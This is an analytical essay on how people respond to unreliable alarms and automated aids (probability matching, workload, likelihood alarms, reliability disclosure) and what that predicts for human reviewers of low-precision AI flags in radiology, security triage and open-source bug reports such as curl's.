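Researchers can tell these operators apart by recording each person's opinion before revealing the aid's verdict. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method where the data allow it. For cases where a person's initial decision differed from the AI's recommendation, it calculates how often people accepted the recommendation when it was right and when it was wrong. The two rates should be equal if people defer at random, and both should equal the AI's accuracy if people are probability matching.

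When people gave only one answer, *Beyond AI advice* compares those who saw the recommendation with a control group that did not. If 40% of the control group disagreed with the AI on a case and 10% of the advised group did, about three-quarters of those who would have disagreed must have changed their minds. This calculation describes groups, so it can't show whether any one person deferred at random.

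In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 participants judged 78 pairs of faces, each visible for two, five or ten seconds, then saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system and answered again. They knew the system was right on 92.3% of pairs. Its six mistakes were on pairs that a real recognition system had classified correctly, but by the smallest margins.

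On average, people did better after seeing the verdict, but worse than the system alone. When the system was wrong, their second answers were less accurate than their first, so some people had abandoned correct answers. The system helped most when the faces were visible for only two seconds. People made more mistakes under time pressure, so the system would have helped more even if they had deferred to it at the same rate throughout. Comparing how often they deferred to right and wrong verdicts would show whether their willingness to defer had changed.

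Each person saw only six wrong verdicts from the aid, too few to estimate how often that person gives way to them, although the 129 people saw 774 in all. Asking for an initial answer may also affect the final one, since people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already given.

Kneeland and Houpt (2021), in *Do people use all information when making decisions with an automated aid?*, had people judge lengths as quickly as possible with the help of a reliable but imperfect aid. Response times suggested that people used only one source of information on each trial, either the aid or what they could see. Both sources influenced their answers over the whole session, so people may have alternated between the two. Performance incentives and early experience of the aid's failures did not change this.

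The best evidence for the random-deferral models is that people alternate, as the models describe. This doesn't support matching in particular, because people can alternate at any rate. People who work under less time pressure may also combine the two sources more often.

Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested whether people combine two ways of using an aid. In two experiments, participants used numerical readings to decide whether a signal was present, and the task was harder for some groups than for others. The researchers fitted three models to the participants' answers. In the first, people shifted their criterion after each verdict from the aid. In the second, they deferred to the aid outright on some trials. The third, in which they switched at random between these two strategies, fitted best.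 If people mix strategies in this way, their overall deferral rate is a poor guide to how often they copy the aid or how far its verdicts shift their criterion.

Showing people the same cases twice, as Murray and colleagues did with faint spots, would help measure the random part. Suppose a person forms the same opinion of a case both times, and it conflicts with the aid's verdict both times. Someone who defers at random 93% of the time will give the same final answer twice on 87% of such cases, and someone who defers at random half the time will do so on only 50%. Someone with a stable criterion will always repeat their answer if the evidence looks equally strong both times.

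## What besides the true-alarm rate changes how often people respond?

A strict matcher's response rate depends only on the true-alarm rate. If 18% of alarms are true, the matcher responds to 18% of them, whether the shift is quiet or busy and whether one alarm is sounding or ten. People's response rates vary much more than this, but they can also stay the same when the true-alarm rate changes. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes for hazards ignored the warnings in both the high- and low-reliability conditions.

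### Workload

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, varied workload while keeping the true-alarm rate the same. Thirty students each completed two half-hour simulated flights, keeping a moving target centred and managing the fuel supply while a second screen warned of engine trouble. For the first and last seven and a half minutes of each flight, they tracked the target by hand and dealt with failing fuel pumps. In between, an autopilot did the tracking and the pumps worked properly. Each flight had 100 alarms, 18 of them true, and the students knew how reliable the system was.

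To respond to an alarm, students had to leave their flight tasks and look up the engines' oil temperature and pressure. They then either corrected a problem or went back to flying. Averaged over two alarm designs, they responded to 51% of alarms when they had less to do and 40% when they had more. Probability matching predicts 18% in both cases. When students were busier, they responded less often to both true and false alarms, so the extra work mainly reduced the total number of responses.

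In the simpler of the two designs, which had one kind of alarm, checking the readings was barely worthwhile. A student who checked after a true alarm and fixed the problem gained three points, while one who ignored it lost three. Checking after a false alarm gained nothing overall, and ignoring it gained one point. The response threshold was therefore one in seven, or 0.14, slightly below the true-alarm rate of 0.18. On average, checking earned about a quarter of a point more than ignoring. If each check lost students more than that on the flight tasks, they should have ignored every alarm.

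Someone following the threshold rule could therefore respond to every alarm when the workload was low and to none when it was high. Over the whole session, that person would respond to about half the alarms and seem to be a mixed responder. Few students can have switched so completely, because the average response rate fell by only 11 points. But in a workplace where the workload varies more, researchers who average over a shift could easily mistake changes in workload for mixed responding.

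### Other alarms nearby

Gilson, Mouloua and colleagues (2001), in *Behavioral Influences of Proximal Alarms*, found a larger effect from other alarms on the same panel. People judged a test alarm, supposedly true 50% or 60% of the time, in an array of five to nine alarms. They weren't told what the other alarms were for. Their confidence in the test alarm, or their rate of responding to it, ranged from 23% to 97%, depending on how many of the others were active.

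The position and timing of the other active alarms also affected people's judgments. Confidence was about 10% higher when the active alarms were right beside the test alarm than when the same number were up to three places away. People also judged the test alarm to be true over 20% more often when the alarms went off together than when they were up to 32 seconds apart, regardless of which came first.

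In a real control room, one fault often sets off several alarms, so people may reasonably treat a second alarm as confirmation of the first. But only strong evidence would justify changes this large. To raise the probability that an alarm is true from 50% to 97%, the pattern of neighbouring alarms would have to be about 32 times as likely with a true alarm as with a false one. Several alarms can also be false for the same reason, such as an electrical fault, which makes a second alarm weaker confirmation.

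Some people knew that the other alarms were functionally related to the test alarm, or that they were independent of it. This information substantially raised or lowered responding, as it should, but did not eliminate the effects of number, position and timing. An independent alarm provides no evidence about whether the test alarm is true, so any remaining influence was a mistake. Nearby alarms can help people pick out true alarms only if the faults are connected; otherwise they change how often people respond without helping them tell true alarms from false ones.

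### Trust, self-confidence and feedback

According to one theory, people follow automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students who used the length of bars on a screen to judge whether products were faulty. On their own, the students had a d' of 1.79, equivalent to being right about 81% of the time. They then worked with an aid that gave a red or green verdict on every product. The aid was right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the rest.

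The results did not support the theory. Students' confidence in their own judgement was unrelated to how far they followed the aid. Those who trusted the aid more after training were more inclined to accept its green signals, but the correlation was only 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Trust did not correlate significantly with following the red signals, which was the closest equivalent to answering an alarm.

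Feedback had a clearer effect. Half the students learned after every decision whether they had been right. Wiczorek and Meyer measured compliance by how far a red verdict lowered a student's criterion for calling a product faulty. With the better aid, the average shift was 0.8 standard deviations without feedback and 1.1 with it. Under the contingent criterion model, the best shift for these students was 1.23. If the students' own ability to judge length stayed the same, the increase from 0.8 to 1.1 would raise the share of red verdicts they followed only from about 91% to 94%.

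Students with feedback also relied more on the better aid's green verdicts. Because they followed both kinds of verdict more, feedback improved their accuracy without making them more inclined to reject products overall. Their d' rose from 2.0 to 2.5, close to the aid's own 2.6. Feedback did not raise their trust in the aid.

With the poorer aid, students did worse than they had alone, and their d' fell to 1.6 with or without feedback. Even an aid less accurate than its user can help if the two make independent errors. Ideal use of this one would have raised d' to about 2.0, although Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that these students should have ignored it. The students' average shift after a red verdict was 0.5 to 0.6, near the best value of 0.47, so they weren't simply giving the aid too much weight. They may have looked at the bars less carefully once they had a verdict, or followed the aid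 inconsistently.

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people think of an aid as a teammate, so they feel they should take some of its advice and contribute something themselves. They did not test this. If it is right, it might help explain why some operators answer some alarms and overrule others even when they have no evidence about any of them.

### Splitting one alarm into levels

A likelihood alarm has several levels, each with its own true-alarm rate. The simplest design adds a second, higher criterion to an ordinary alarm. Readings between the two criteria set off a warning, and readings above the higher one set off a more urgent alarm. The total number of alerts stays the same, but operators can tell which ones are more likely to be true.

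Dividing alarms into high-level and low-level alerts should help even people who keep matching. Suppose an ordinary alarm goes off 100 times and is true 25 times. A second criterion separates these alarms into 20 high-level alerts, 16 of them true, and 80 low-level alerts, 9 of them true.

| Alerts | Number | True | Answered by a matcher | True alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm | 100 | 25 | 25 | 6.25 |
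| High level | 20 | 16 | 16 | 12.8 |
| Low level | 80 | 9 | 9 | 1.0 |

The matcher still answers 25 alerts in all, but the expected number of true ones rises from 6.25 to 13.8, or from 25% to 55%. Matching at every level always leaves the total unchanged, because a matcher answers as many alerts at each level as there are true ones. If the levels have true-alarm rates that average p over all alerts, with variance v, the share of true alerts answered is

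p + v/p

With one level, v is zero and the share is p. Splitting the alarms into levels with different true-alarm rates makes v positive, so the matcher catches more real problems with the same number of responses.

Someone who already follows the threshold rule gains from having two alarm levels only if the threshold lies between the levels' true-alarm rates, which are 80% and 11% in this example. If missing a problem is nine times as bad as a false response, the threshold is 10%, so the best policy is still to answer every alarm. If it is only three times as bad, the threshold is 25%, and the operator should answer the high level and ignore the low one. That policy has a total penalty of 31, compared with 75 for the best use of the ordinary alarm.

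### Do graded alarms work in practice?

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood alarm displays*, gave people a tracking task and a second task of deciding whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. An automatic monitor indicated how likely a signal was. They concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks and do not necessarily add to the demands on it, but the study had only four participants.

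The second design in Bustamante and Bliss's experiment was a likelihood alarm. It split the same 100 alarms into 16 that were 88% likely to be true and 84 that were 5% likely. The students used both designs, in different sessions.

| Share of alarms answered | Ordinary alarm | Likelihood alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 54% | 37% |
| True alarms | 56% | 80% |
| False alarms | 54% | 27% |

With the ordinary alarm, students answered true and false alarms at nearly the same rate, as expected when nothing distinguishes them. With the likelihood alarm, they answered fewer alarms in total but many more of the true ones. This improvement for true alarms was greater when the students were busy. If they read the engine data correctly, their response rates with the likelihood alarm would have earned them about 92 points a session on the engine task, compared with 44 with the ordinary alarm.

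They still did not match their response rate to the true-alarm rate at each level. If they could not tell true alarms from false ones within a level, the figures imply that they answered about 96% of high-level alarms and 25% of low-level ones, the latter being five times the true-alarm rate at that level. The levels also differed in colour, wording and pitch, so students may have responded partly to apparent urgency. Bustamante and Bliss doubt that this mattered much, citing research by Burt and colleagues suggesting that an alarm's true-alarm rate outweighs any effect of how urgent it seems.

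A graded alarm can also improve people's choices without reducing how often they respond. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays*, divided 40 students among four versions of a similar flight task. When 10% of alarms were true, students with ordinary alarms scored 0.51 for accuracy, on a scale where someone who answers every alarm scores 0.50. Students with a graded, or "likelihood", alarm scored 0.77. The two groups' general tendency to respond was almost the same, at 0.41 and 0.43. When 90% of alarms were true, nearly everyone answered every alarm, and the graded levels made no difference.

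In the simulated chemical plant, people also used the alert levels to decide which alerts to check. In this experiment, which Wiczorek and Manzey published in 2014, 60 participants had either an ordinary alarm or one with separate alarms and warnings. The high-level alarms were true 88% of the time. Half of the participants could check the alerts. Wiczorek and Meyer cite the experiment as evidence that people can accept the alerts that are more likely to be true and judge the others for themselves.

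| Response | Ordinary alarm | High-level alarm | Low-level warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted on it, when checking was impossible | 67% | 99% | 31% |
| Acted on it without checking, when checking was possible | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| Checked it | 92% | 37% | 92% |

When people could not check alerts, those with the likelihood alarm acted on fewer of them (47% against 67%) and made fewer wrong decisions. When people could check, both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but those with the likelihood alarm checked less often. They also completed more chemical orders in both conditions. The cry-wolf effect persisted but shifted to the alerts least likely to be true. People ignored most of these warnings when they could not check them.

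In a recent, less encouraging experiment, Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had graduate students search baggage images for items such as knives and guns. Of the images, 30% contained such an item. An aid gave either two verdicts, "Danger" and "Safe", or four, with "Warning" and "Possible safe" added for less certain cases. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

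The graded verdicts made no significant difference when the aid was 70% or 80% accurate. At 90%, people did worse with them, averaging a d' of 1.87, compared with about 2.8 with the two-way verdict and 2.56 for the aid alone. Zhou suggests that finer distinctions add little and may cause confusion when an aid is nearly always right. At 90% accuracy, only 7 images in 100 received a "Warning".

This result is weak evidence. Each accuracy group had only six people, and Zhou had excluded another participant for being less accurate than the aid, even though doing worse than the aid was one of the outcomes under study. Participants could also have ignored the grading by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe", so the extra levels did not have to reduce accuracy. Still, Zhou found no benefit from grading when the system was most reliable, and neither did Clark and Bustamante,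 so the case for likelihood alarms is strongest where most alarms are false.

### Telling people how reliable the alarm is

A cheaper remedy is to leave the alarm alone and tell people how often it is right. Schuler's reanalysis of the drone experiment by Du and colleagues shows that the choice of figure matters. Each of three groups of 20 students received a different kind of information about the aid. These are the figures for the less reliable aid, with students' behaviour in the second half of the session:

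| Information given | Figures for the aid | Alarms accepted without checking | Silences accepted without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 30% | 49% |
| True-alarm rate and NPV | 54% and 92% | 17% | 85% |
| Hit rate and correct-rejection rate | 87% and 69% | 31% | 36% |

The correct-rejection rate is the share of harmless cases in which the aid stays silent. This aid's rate of 69% makes its silences seem unreliable, although 92% of them were correct, and students who saw that rate checked most silences. Students who knew the true-alarm rate and the negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of silences that are correct, checked far fewer and had the highest total scores. The groups did not differ statistically significantly in how often they accepted alarms.

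Schuler then compared telling people the true-alarm rate and NPV with telling them nothing. Three groups of 26 students used the same aid, with a true-alarm rate of 0.67 and an NPV of 0.75. One group got no figures, one got percentages, and one got frequencies, such as the number of correct alarms out of a total. In the last 25 of 100 trials, the groups accepted 55%, 57% and 55% of alarms without checking, and their total scores did not differ significantly.

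Students with information may have adjusted sooner. Their blind compliance had reached its final level by the third quarter of the session, while the uninformed group's was still rising. But the uninformed students came from Schuler's earlier experiment, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. All the students saw after each trial whether they had been right, so the uninformed ones could work out the odds themselves. Telling operators the odds might matter more in a workplace where they seldom learn which alarms were true.

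An operator who knows the true-alarm rate still can't tell from it which alarms to answer. In *Dual-Task Performance as a Function of Individual Alarm Validity*, Bliss, Jeans and Prioux (1996) studied information about both the true-alarm rate and the validity of individual alarms, using 100 students who responded to alarms during a tracking task. According to Bustamante and Bliss, extra information about whether each alarm was valid helped people most when their alarm system was unreliable.

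### Training people to recognise true alarms

Bliss and Chancey (2014), in *An investigation of training strategies to improve alarm reactions*, taught people to judge whether an alarm was true from the pattern of sensor activity before it. Trained participants reacted faster and more appropriately, so the training seems to have also helped them choose which alarms to respond to. People also reacted better when the alarms were more reliable.

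In a second experiment, the clue was the time between the sensor activity and the alarm. Fifty-six participants practised estimating time by repetition alone, with feedback, or with feedback and a technique for dividing an interval into smaller parts. *Training time estimation to improve alarm reactions* almost certainly describes the same experiment, and adds that the students had five training sessions.

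The three methods worked about equally well, because participants paid more attention to the advertised reliability than to the interval. Disclosing reliability may therefore interfere with training. People who hear that 60% of alarms are true may settle on a general response rate and neglect evidence that would have shown them which alarms were true. Bliss and Chancey call for tests with realistic tasks and experienced operators, who would have had much longer to learn what a true alarm looks like.

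### Requiring a response to every alarm

An employer can also take the decision away from operators, as airlines usually do with collision-avoidance alerts. If everyone obeys, a rule that requires a response to every alarm raises the response rate to 100% for true and false alarms alike, without helping anyone tell them apart. In the earlier example, where a quarter of alarms were true, such a rule would do much less harm than matching if missing a problem is nine times as bad as a false response, but more harm if it is only twice as bad.

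Experienced pilots seem to follow established procedures even when alarms are unreliable. Twenty commercial pilots flew a simulated round trip between Washington and Boston, with pressurisation alarms that were true 60% or 80% of the time. They carried out the procedure at both levels of reliability, apparently because their training compelled them to, but they still responded faster and more often to more relevant alarms.

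Requiring a response also makes the designer's choice of criterion more important, because operators can't compensate for an oversensitive alarm by ignoring it. With a likelihood alarm, an employer could require a response only at the high level. In Bustamante and Bliss's system, that rule would catch 14 of the 18 true alarms with two unnecessary looks at the engine data. When the students chose for themselves, they caught about as many but looked unnecessarily about 22 times. To catch the other four, the rule would have to require responses to 84 low-level alarms as well, which makes sense only if missing a true alarm would have very serious consequences.

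## What does the finding predict for people who review low-precision AI flags?

An AI system that flags suspicious logins, possible blood clots or likely software bugs for a person to review is a kind of alarm. Its precision, the share of flags that are true, is its true-alarm rate, and its recall, the share of bad items it flags, is its hit rate. If reviewers probability-match, they will act on a share of flags equal to the precision. This prediction and the figures that follow from it are extrapolated from alarm experiments.

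### Nine bad items out of a hundred

Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are bad. An AI flags 90 of the bad items and 810 good ones, so its recall is 90% and its precision is 10%. A reviewer who matches the precision acts on 10% of the 900 flags, which is 90. Because the reviewer picks them without regard to which are true, about 9 of the 90 are bad items and 81 are good ones. The reviewer therefore lets through about 81 of the 90 bad items that the AI flagged.

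Suppose a better AI flags the same 90 bad items but only 360 good ones. Precision doubles to 20%, so the matcher acts on 20% of the 450 flags, which is 90 again. Of those 90, 18 are bad items, twice as many as before, although the reviewer acts on the same number of flags.

The same thing happens with any numbers. Let B be the number of bad items, r the recall and p the precision. The AI produces rB true flags and rB/p flags in all. A matcher acts on a share p of them, which comes to rB, and a share p of those are true, so

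bad items caught = B × r × p

A matching reviewer therefore catches bad items in proportion to the AI's recall times its precision. This matters when setting the AI's flagging threshold, because lowering it raises recall but usually reduces precision. The next table shows the effect of moving the first AI's threshold, assuming that its scores for good and bad items follow two normal curves of equal width (which gives it a d' of about 2.67).

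| Recall | Flags | Precision | Bad items a matcher catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2,743 | 4% | 3.5 |
| 90% | 900 | 10% | 9 |
| 75% | 300 | 25% | 19 |
| 50% | 87 | 57% | 29 |
| 30% | 37 | 82% | 24 |

A cautious manager might lower the threshold until the AI flagged 98 of the 100 bad items. Reviewers who matched would then catch three or four of them. They would catch the most, about 29, if the AI flagged only half of the bad items.

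With T true flags among F flags, the matcher catches T²/F bad items. Lowering the threshold slightly therefore raises the catch only if the share of true flags among those added is more than half the current precision. Going from 900 flags to 2,743 adds 1,843 flags, of which 8 (0.4%) are true, far below the 5% needed.

Real mixed responders would probably do better than this. If we add the excess of about 14 percentage points seen in the simulated chemical plant to the response rate at every threshold, the five catches rise to roughly 17, 22, 29, 36 and 29. The best threshold in the table is still the one that flags half of the bad items.

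None of this applies to a reviewer who acts on every flag. That reviewer catches every bad item the AI flags, so lowering the AI's threshold always catches more bad items, but it also makes the reviewer act on more good ones.

### Four kinds of reviewer, 90 actions each

A manager who knew only that reviewers had acted on 90 of the 900 flags could not tell whether they were matching. The table shows four groups that would all produce this total, and what would happen if the AI stopped flagging 450 good items, which would double its precision.

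| Reviewers | Caught at 10% precision | Caught at 20% precision |
|---|---|---|
| All match | 9 | 18 |
| One in ten acts on every flag, the rest on none | 9 | 9, or more if some thresholds lie between 10% and 20% |
| All verify, acting on 70% of true flags and 3.3% of false ones | 63 | 63 |
| All have time for only a tenth of their flags, and pick them at random | 9 | 18 |

As with alarms, two clusters of individual response rates would suggest all-or-none responding, and responding much more often to true flags than to false ones would suggest that reviewers verify the flags.

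Reviewers who run out of time are the hardest to tell from matchers. If the number of true flags stays the same, both would keep acting on the same number of flags. Doubling the number of items while keeping precision at 10% would distinguish them. A matcher who had acted on 90 flags would then act on 180, while a reviewer with time for only 90 would still act on 90.

To distinguish all four, an organisation would need to record every flag, who received it, whether they opened it, what they did and whether the flag was true. Someone who did not know the reviewer's decision would have to judge whether flags were true, including a sample of those that reviewers dismissed or never opened. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on security alerts, calls the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision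 the "uninvestigated rate" and treats a high rate as a sign of alert fatigue.

Even a short record would be enough to distinguish reviewers who verify flags from those who match probabilities. Among 200 flags at 10% precision, 20 are true. A matcher would act on about 2 of those 20, and the verifying reviewer in the table would act on about 14. Distinguishing matchers from people who ignore nearly every flag takes more data, and is almost impossible at very low precision. If 1% of flags are true, a matcher acts on about 2 flags in 200, and someone who has given up on the system might do the same.

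### Students sorting login alerts

The closest thing to a test is an experiment on intrusion alerts, which are security software's warnings of possible break-ins. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, asked 52 people, most of them students, to play junior security analysts. Each alert concerned a user who had apparently logged in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time between logins. Participants had to either escalate the alert to a senior analyst or dismiss it.

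Each alert showed participants the number of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider and the chance that the user had hidden their location with a virtual private network. A "Security Playbook" gave typical travel times and explained how to weigh the details. Nobody told participants how many alerts were true, and they got no feedback during the main task.

Roden analysed 51 participants in two groups. Half of the first group's 50 alerts were true. Roden's thesis reports 2 true alerts among the second group's 50, but a later account of the same experiment, *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), reports 7. The number of true alerts in the whole pool of 73 also rose from 25 in the thesis to 30 in the later paper, so the researchers apparently relabelled five alerts in between.

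The next table uses both counts. The paper's figures for false alerts are estimates worked out from its average accuracy.

| Group and source | Alerts that were true | True alerts escalated | False alerts escalated | All alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, thesis | 50% | 84% | 32% | 58% |
| First, paper | 50% | 78% | 28% | 53% |
| Second, thesis | 4% | 98% | 26% | 29% |
| Second, paper | 14% | 69% | 23% | 29% |

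On either count, participants escalated true alerts far more often than false ones, as verifying reviewers would. Matchers in the second group would have escalated 4% or 14% of both kinds. (The two overall rates for the first group ought to agree, since they describe the same decisions. The relabelling probably changed that group's count of true alerts as well, although the paper still gives 25.)

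The second group escalated far fewer alerts overall, mostly because it had fewer true alerts to escalate. Its overall rate would have fallen to about 35% even if its members had escalated true and false alerts at the same rates as the first group. Most of the drop is therefore not evidence of partial matching. Participants were only slightly more sceptical of each alert when nearly all were false, and one said they had escalated extra alerts "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

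The second group also took longer, at 21 seconds per alert compared with 16. People may check more carefully when most alerts are false, but the difference could also come from how Roden formed the groups. A mix-up over login slips put a whole class of 20 students in the first group, and most of the volunteers from outside the classes, who generally worked slowly, ended up in the second. The experiment also lost a planned third group with 20% true alerts because of the mix-up.

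This is better evidence for verification than against matching. People can match their response rate to the true-alarm rate only if they have some idea of what that rate is, and these participants had to infer it from alerts they had judged themselves. They also had an hour at most, no other work, and enough evidence to tell whether most of the alerts were true or false.

People may also check alerts less accurately when true ones are very rare. Roden describes an experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock gave 30 people 300 emails each, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. People detected a smaller share of the attacks when attacks were rarer. Dutt and colleagues found that people trained on mostly false alerts were later worse at sorting a new set than people trained on an even mix. Someone who conscientiously checks AI flags with 1% precision could therefore still miss many of the true ones,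 partly because they have had little practice recognising them.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a planned trial with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners, but its results so far come from simulation.

### Radiologists and blood clots

Much larger datasets exist for flags that are usually right. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at one American hospital system who read 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the AI found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a heat map over the suspicious area.

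Radiologists agreed with 84% of these flags on average. They rejected 30% in the first year and 12% by the second. If they were matching, the flags' precision would have had to rise from about 70% to 88% in that time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that rejections may instead have fallen because radiologists learned when the AI was right or gradually came to defer to it.

Radiologists varied widely around the average, as people did in the alarm experiments. Some rejected half of the flags and others accepted nearly all of them, even after five years. Those who hovered the mouse over about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of flags, while those who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45% both agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the 8% group simply bypassed the AI and the 45% group examined its findings closely, which would mean that two quite different habits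 produced the same rate of agreement.

However, agreement doesn't show which radiologists were right. The closest thing to a check on whether each flag was correct is the radiologist's report, which is also the response being studied. The first studies of air traffic controllers had the same limitation.

Radiologists may also disagree about how much of a burden false flags are. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey about a system for detecting bleeding in the skull, specialists in brain imaging were more likely than others to say that the time spent on false flags outweighed the benefit. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the survey recorded opinions, not behaviour. But this kind of disagreement would lead some reviewers to look at every flag and others to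 look at none.

### Better precision can leave harder flags

People who verify flags may judge the remaining false ones less well when precision improves, contrary to the assumption behind the table of four reviewers. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people checking matches that commercial face recognition systems had made between photographs. Even untrained reviewers caught many false matches, but their detection rate fell by more than half at the strictest setting, where the systems match only about one in 100,000 pairs of different people. The false matches that remain at a strict threshold are presumably of people who look very alike.

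In the earlier example, verifying reviewers acted on 27 of the 810 false flags. If the better AI drops the 450 that were easiest to dismiss, all 27 mistakes could remain among the other 360. The reviewers would then save time but make just as many false actions. A matcher, who does not look at the evidence, would make 72 instead of 81. Reviewers' detection rates also varied between face recognition systems with similar error rates, so how well people verify depends partly on which AI they are checking.

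Comparing acceptance with precision can mislead when the two figures come from different sets of items. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes AI judges that flag faults in AI-generated video advertisements. Five reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about how a product looked. On a second set of scenes, the judge's precision was only 46%, measured against separate reviews done without access to its findings. The first set probably contained more faults, since the judge flagged 70% of its scenes and 47% of those in the second. If the judge's hit and false-alarm rates were the same in both sets, its precision in the first would have been at least 79%, and reviewers would have accepted slightly fewer findings than were true, despite the apparent over-acceptance.

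The reviewers also accepted flags from some judges more often than from others. They rejected 153 of 187 flags about pronunciation. So they did not respond to all AI flags at a single rate, though they may have had a separate rate for each judge.

The flags may have changed what people counted as a fault. One reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague when neither could see the AI's findings. When the same reviewer could see them, they marked 59% of scenes, close to the 64% that others marked in the same advertisements. If reviewers' standards move towards the AI's, their verdicts aren't an independent measure of its precision.

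### Bug reports found by AI

Volunteers who maintain open-source software now receive many reports of bugs that an AI found by reading their code. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects between January 2024 and September 2026. AI was involved in 0.7% of the reports in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. In most of the AI-involved reports, a person had encountered the bug first and used AI to diagnose it or write it up. In 396, the AI had discovered the bug, and these are the closest equivalent to AI flags.

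Maintainers confirmed 26% of the 396 reports, rejected 12% and left 62% undecided. Precision is therefore 68% among the reports with a verdict, but it could be anywhere from 26% to 88% across all 396, depending on how many of the undecided reports are valid. Because that range is so wide, almost any response rate could look like probability matching.

Compared with bug reports that had no known AI involvement, in the same project and quarter, maintainers took 0.93 fewer steps per report, such as reproducing the failure or looking into the code, when AI had found the bug. They took 0.46 more when AI had only helped a person report it. The drop for AI-found bugs could be a cry-wolf effect. It could also be a sensible choice, because half of these bugs were found by inspecting code and only 14% by using the software, so ignoring one was less likely to leave a user stuck.

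Among AI-involved reports with a verdict, the valid share rose by 4.9 percentage points a quarter. If maintainers were probability matching, they should have dealt with a growing share of reports, but the undecided share rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. However, the number of AI-involved reports increased more than sixfold in that time, and recent reports had had less time to receive a verdict. The rise in undecided reports is therefore only weak evidence against matching, and it suggests that maintainers ran short of time.

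Liu and colleagues also submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs of their own, after checking that each report was reproducible and that a person had verified its claims. Maintainers accepted 37 and rejected 2. The comparison with the other 396 wasn't controlled, but it fits the idea that reviewers respond better to a flag when it comes with something they can test.

### How curl closed its doors

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, at one point stopped answering flags altogether. The order of events in 2026 does not support reading this as the all-or-none pattern, with the whole project ignoring every flag because too few were true.

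Liu and colleagues report that by January, after a surge of poor submissions, maintainers were confirming fewer than 5% of security reports as vulnerabilities. The project responded to this low precision by ending its bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities. This removed a reason to send bad reports, but the maintainers kept accepting reports.

Report quality then recovered quickly. The project's blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) put the share of confirmed reports at 15% to 16%, as high as before AI-written reports became common. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them involved AI.

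The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports only after this. The pause, announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), ran from 1 July to 3 August and exempted customers with paid support contracts. They attributed it to exhaustion after about four months of pressure. Both a matcher and someone following a threshold would have responded to more reports as precision tripled, but the maintainers' response rate fell to almost zero.

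Workload explains this better. In most alarm experiments, a true alarm takes no more effort to answer than a false one, but a true vulnerability report has to be analysed, fixed and announced. If the number of reports doubled and the share confirmed tripled, there would be six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. More precise flags can therefore add to the workload of a team that is already overloaded. The maintainers later reported in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the month had gone well, but that they did not yet know whether attackers had gained from it.

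Daniel Stenberg, one of the maintainers, writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports were "practically gone" by October. He rejected calls to ignore AI reports because some describe real vulnerabilities, and leaving those unfixed would harm users. This is the threshold argument that a miss is bad enough to justify looking at every report.

Instead, the curl team required reporters from 26 October to post low- and medium-severity problems in public, where anyone could help assess them, and to send only the serious ones privately. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, noted that over 90% of past submissions had quickly turned out to be below high severity.

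In November the curl maintainers received 45 vulnerability reports at once from an automated scanner run by the AI company Anthropic. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that they assessed all 45 and confirmed 5, a precision of 11%. A reviewer who matched probabilities would have investigated five reports at random and probably found one vulnerability or none. The maintainers are a clear example of reviewers who verify, although the precision figure depends on their own verdicts.

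Of the 45 reports, 5 identified vulnerabilities and another 36 identified ordinary bugs, so 91% identified a real problem. The project had recently made its definition of a vulnerability stricter. A reviewer who matched would follow up on 5 reports if they counted only vulnerabilities as true, or 41 if they counted any real bug.

### Explanations, queues and late answers

AI flags differ from laboratory alarms in several ways that could make matching less common, or harder to recognise.

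Many flags come with an explanation, such as a heat map or a test that triggers the bug. These explanations are validity information, which people in alarm experiments mostly used when they had it. However, Liu and colleagues found that AI-involved reports were more complete than others but no more likely to be valid, and that maintainers rejected 24% of AI-generated reproducers (steps or code meant to make the bug appear), against 5% of others. If reviewers learn that the explanations are as unreliable as the flags, they may stop reading them, which would leave them in the same position as someone who hears an alarm with no other information.

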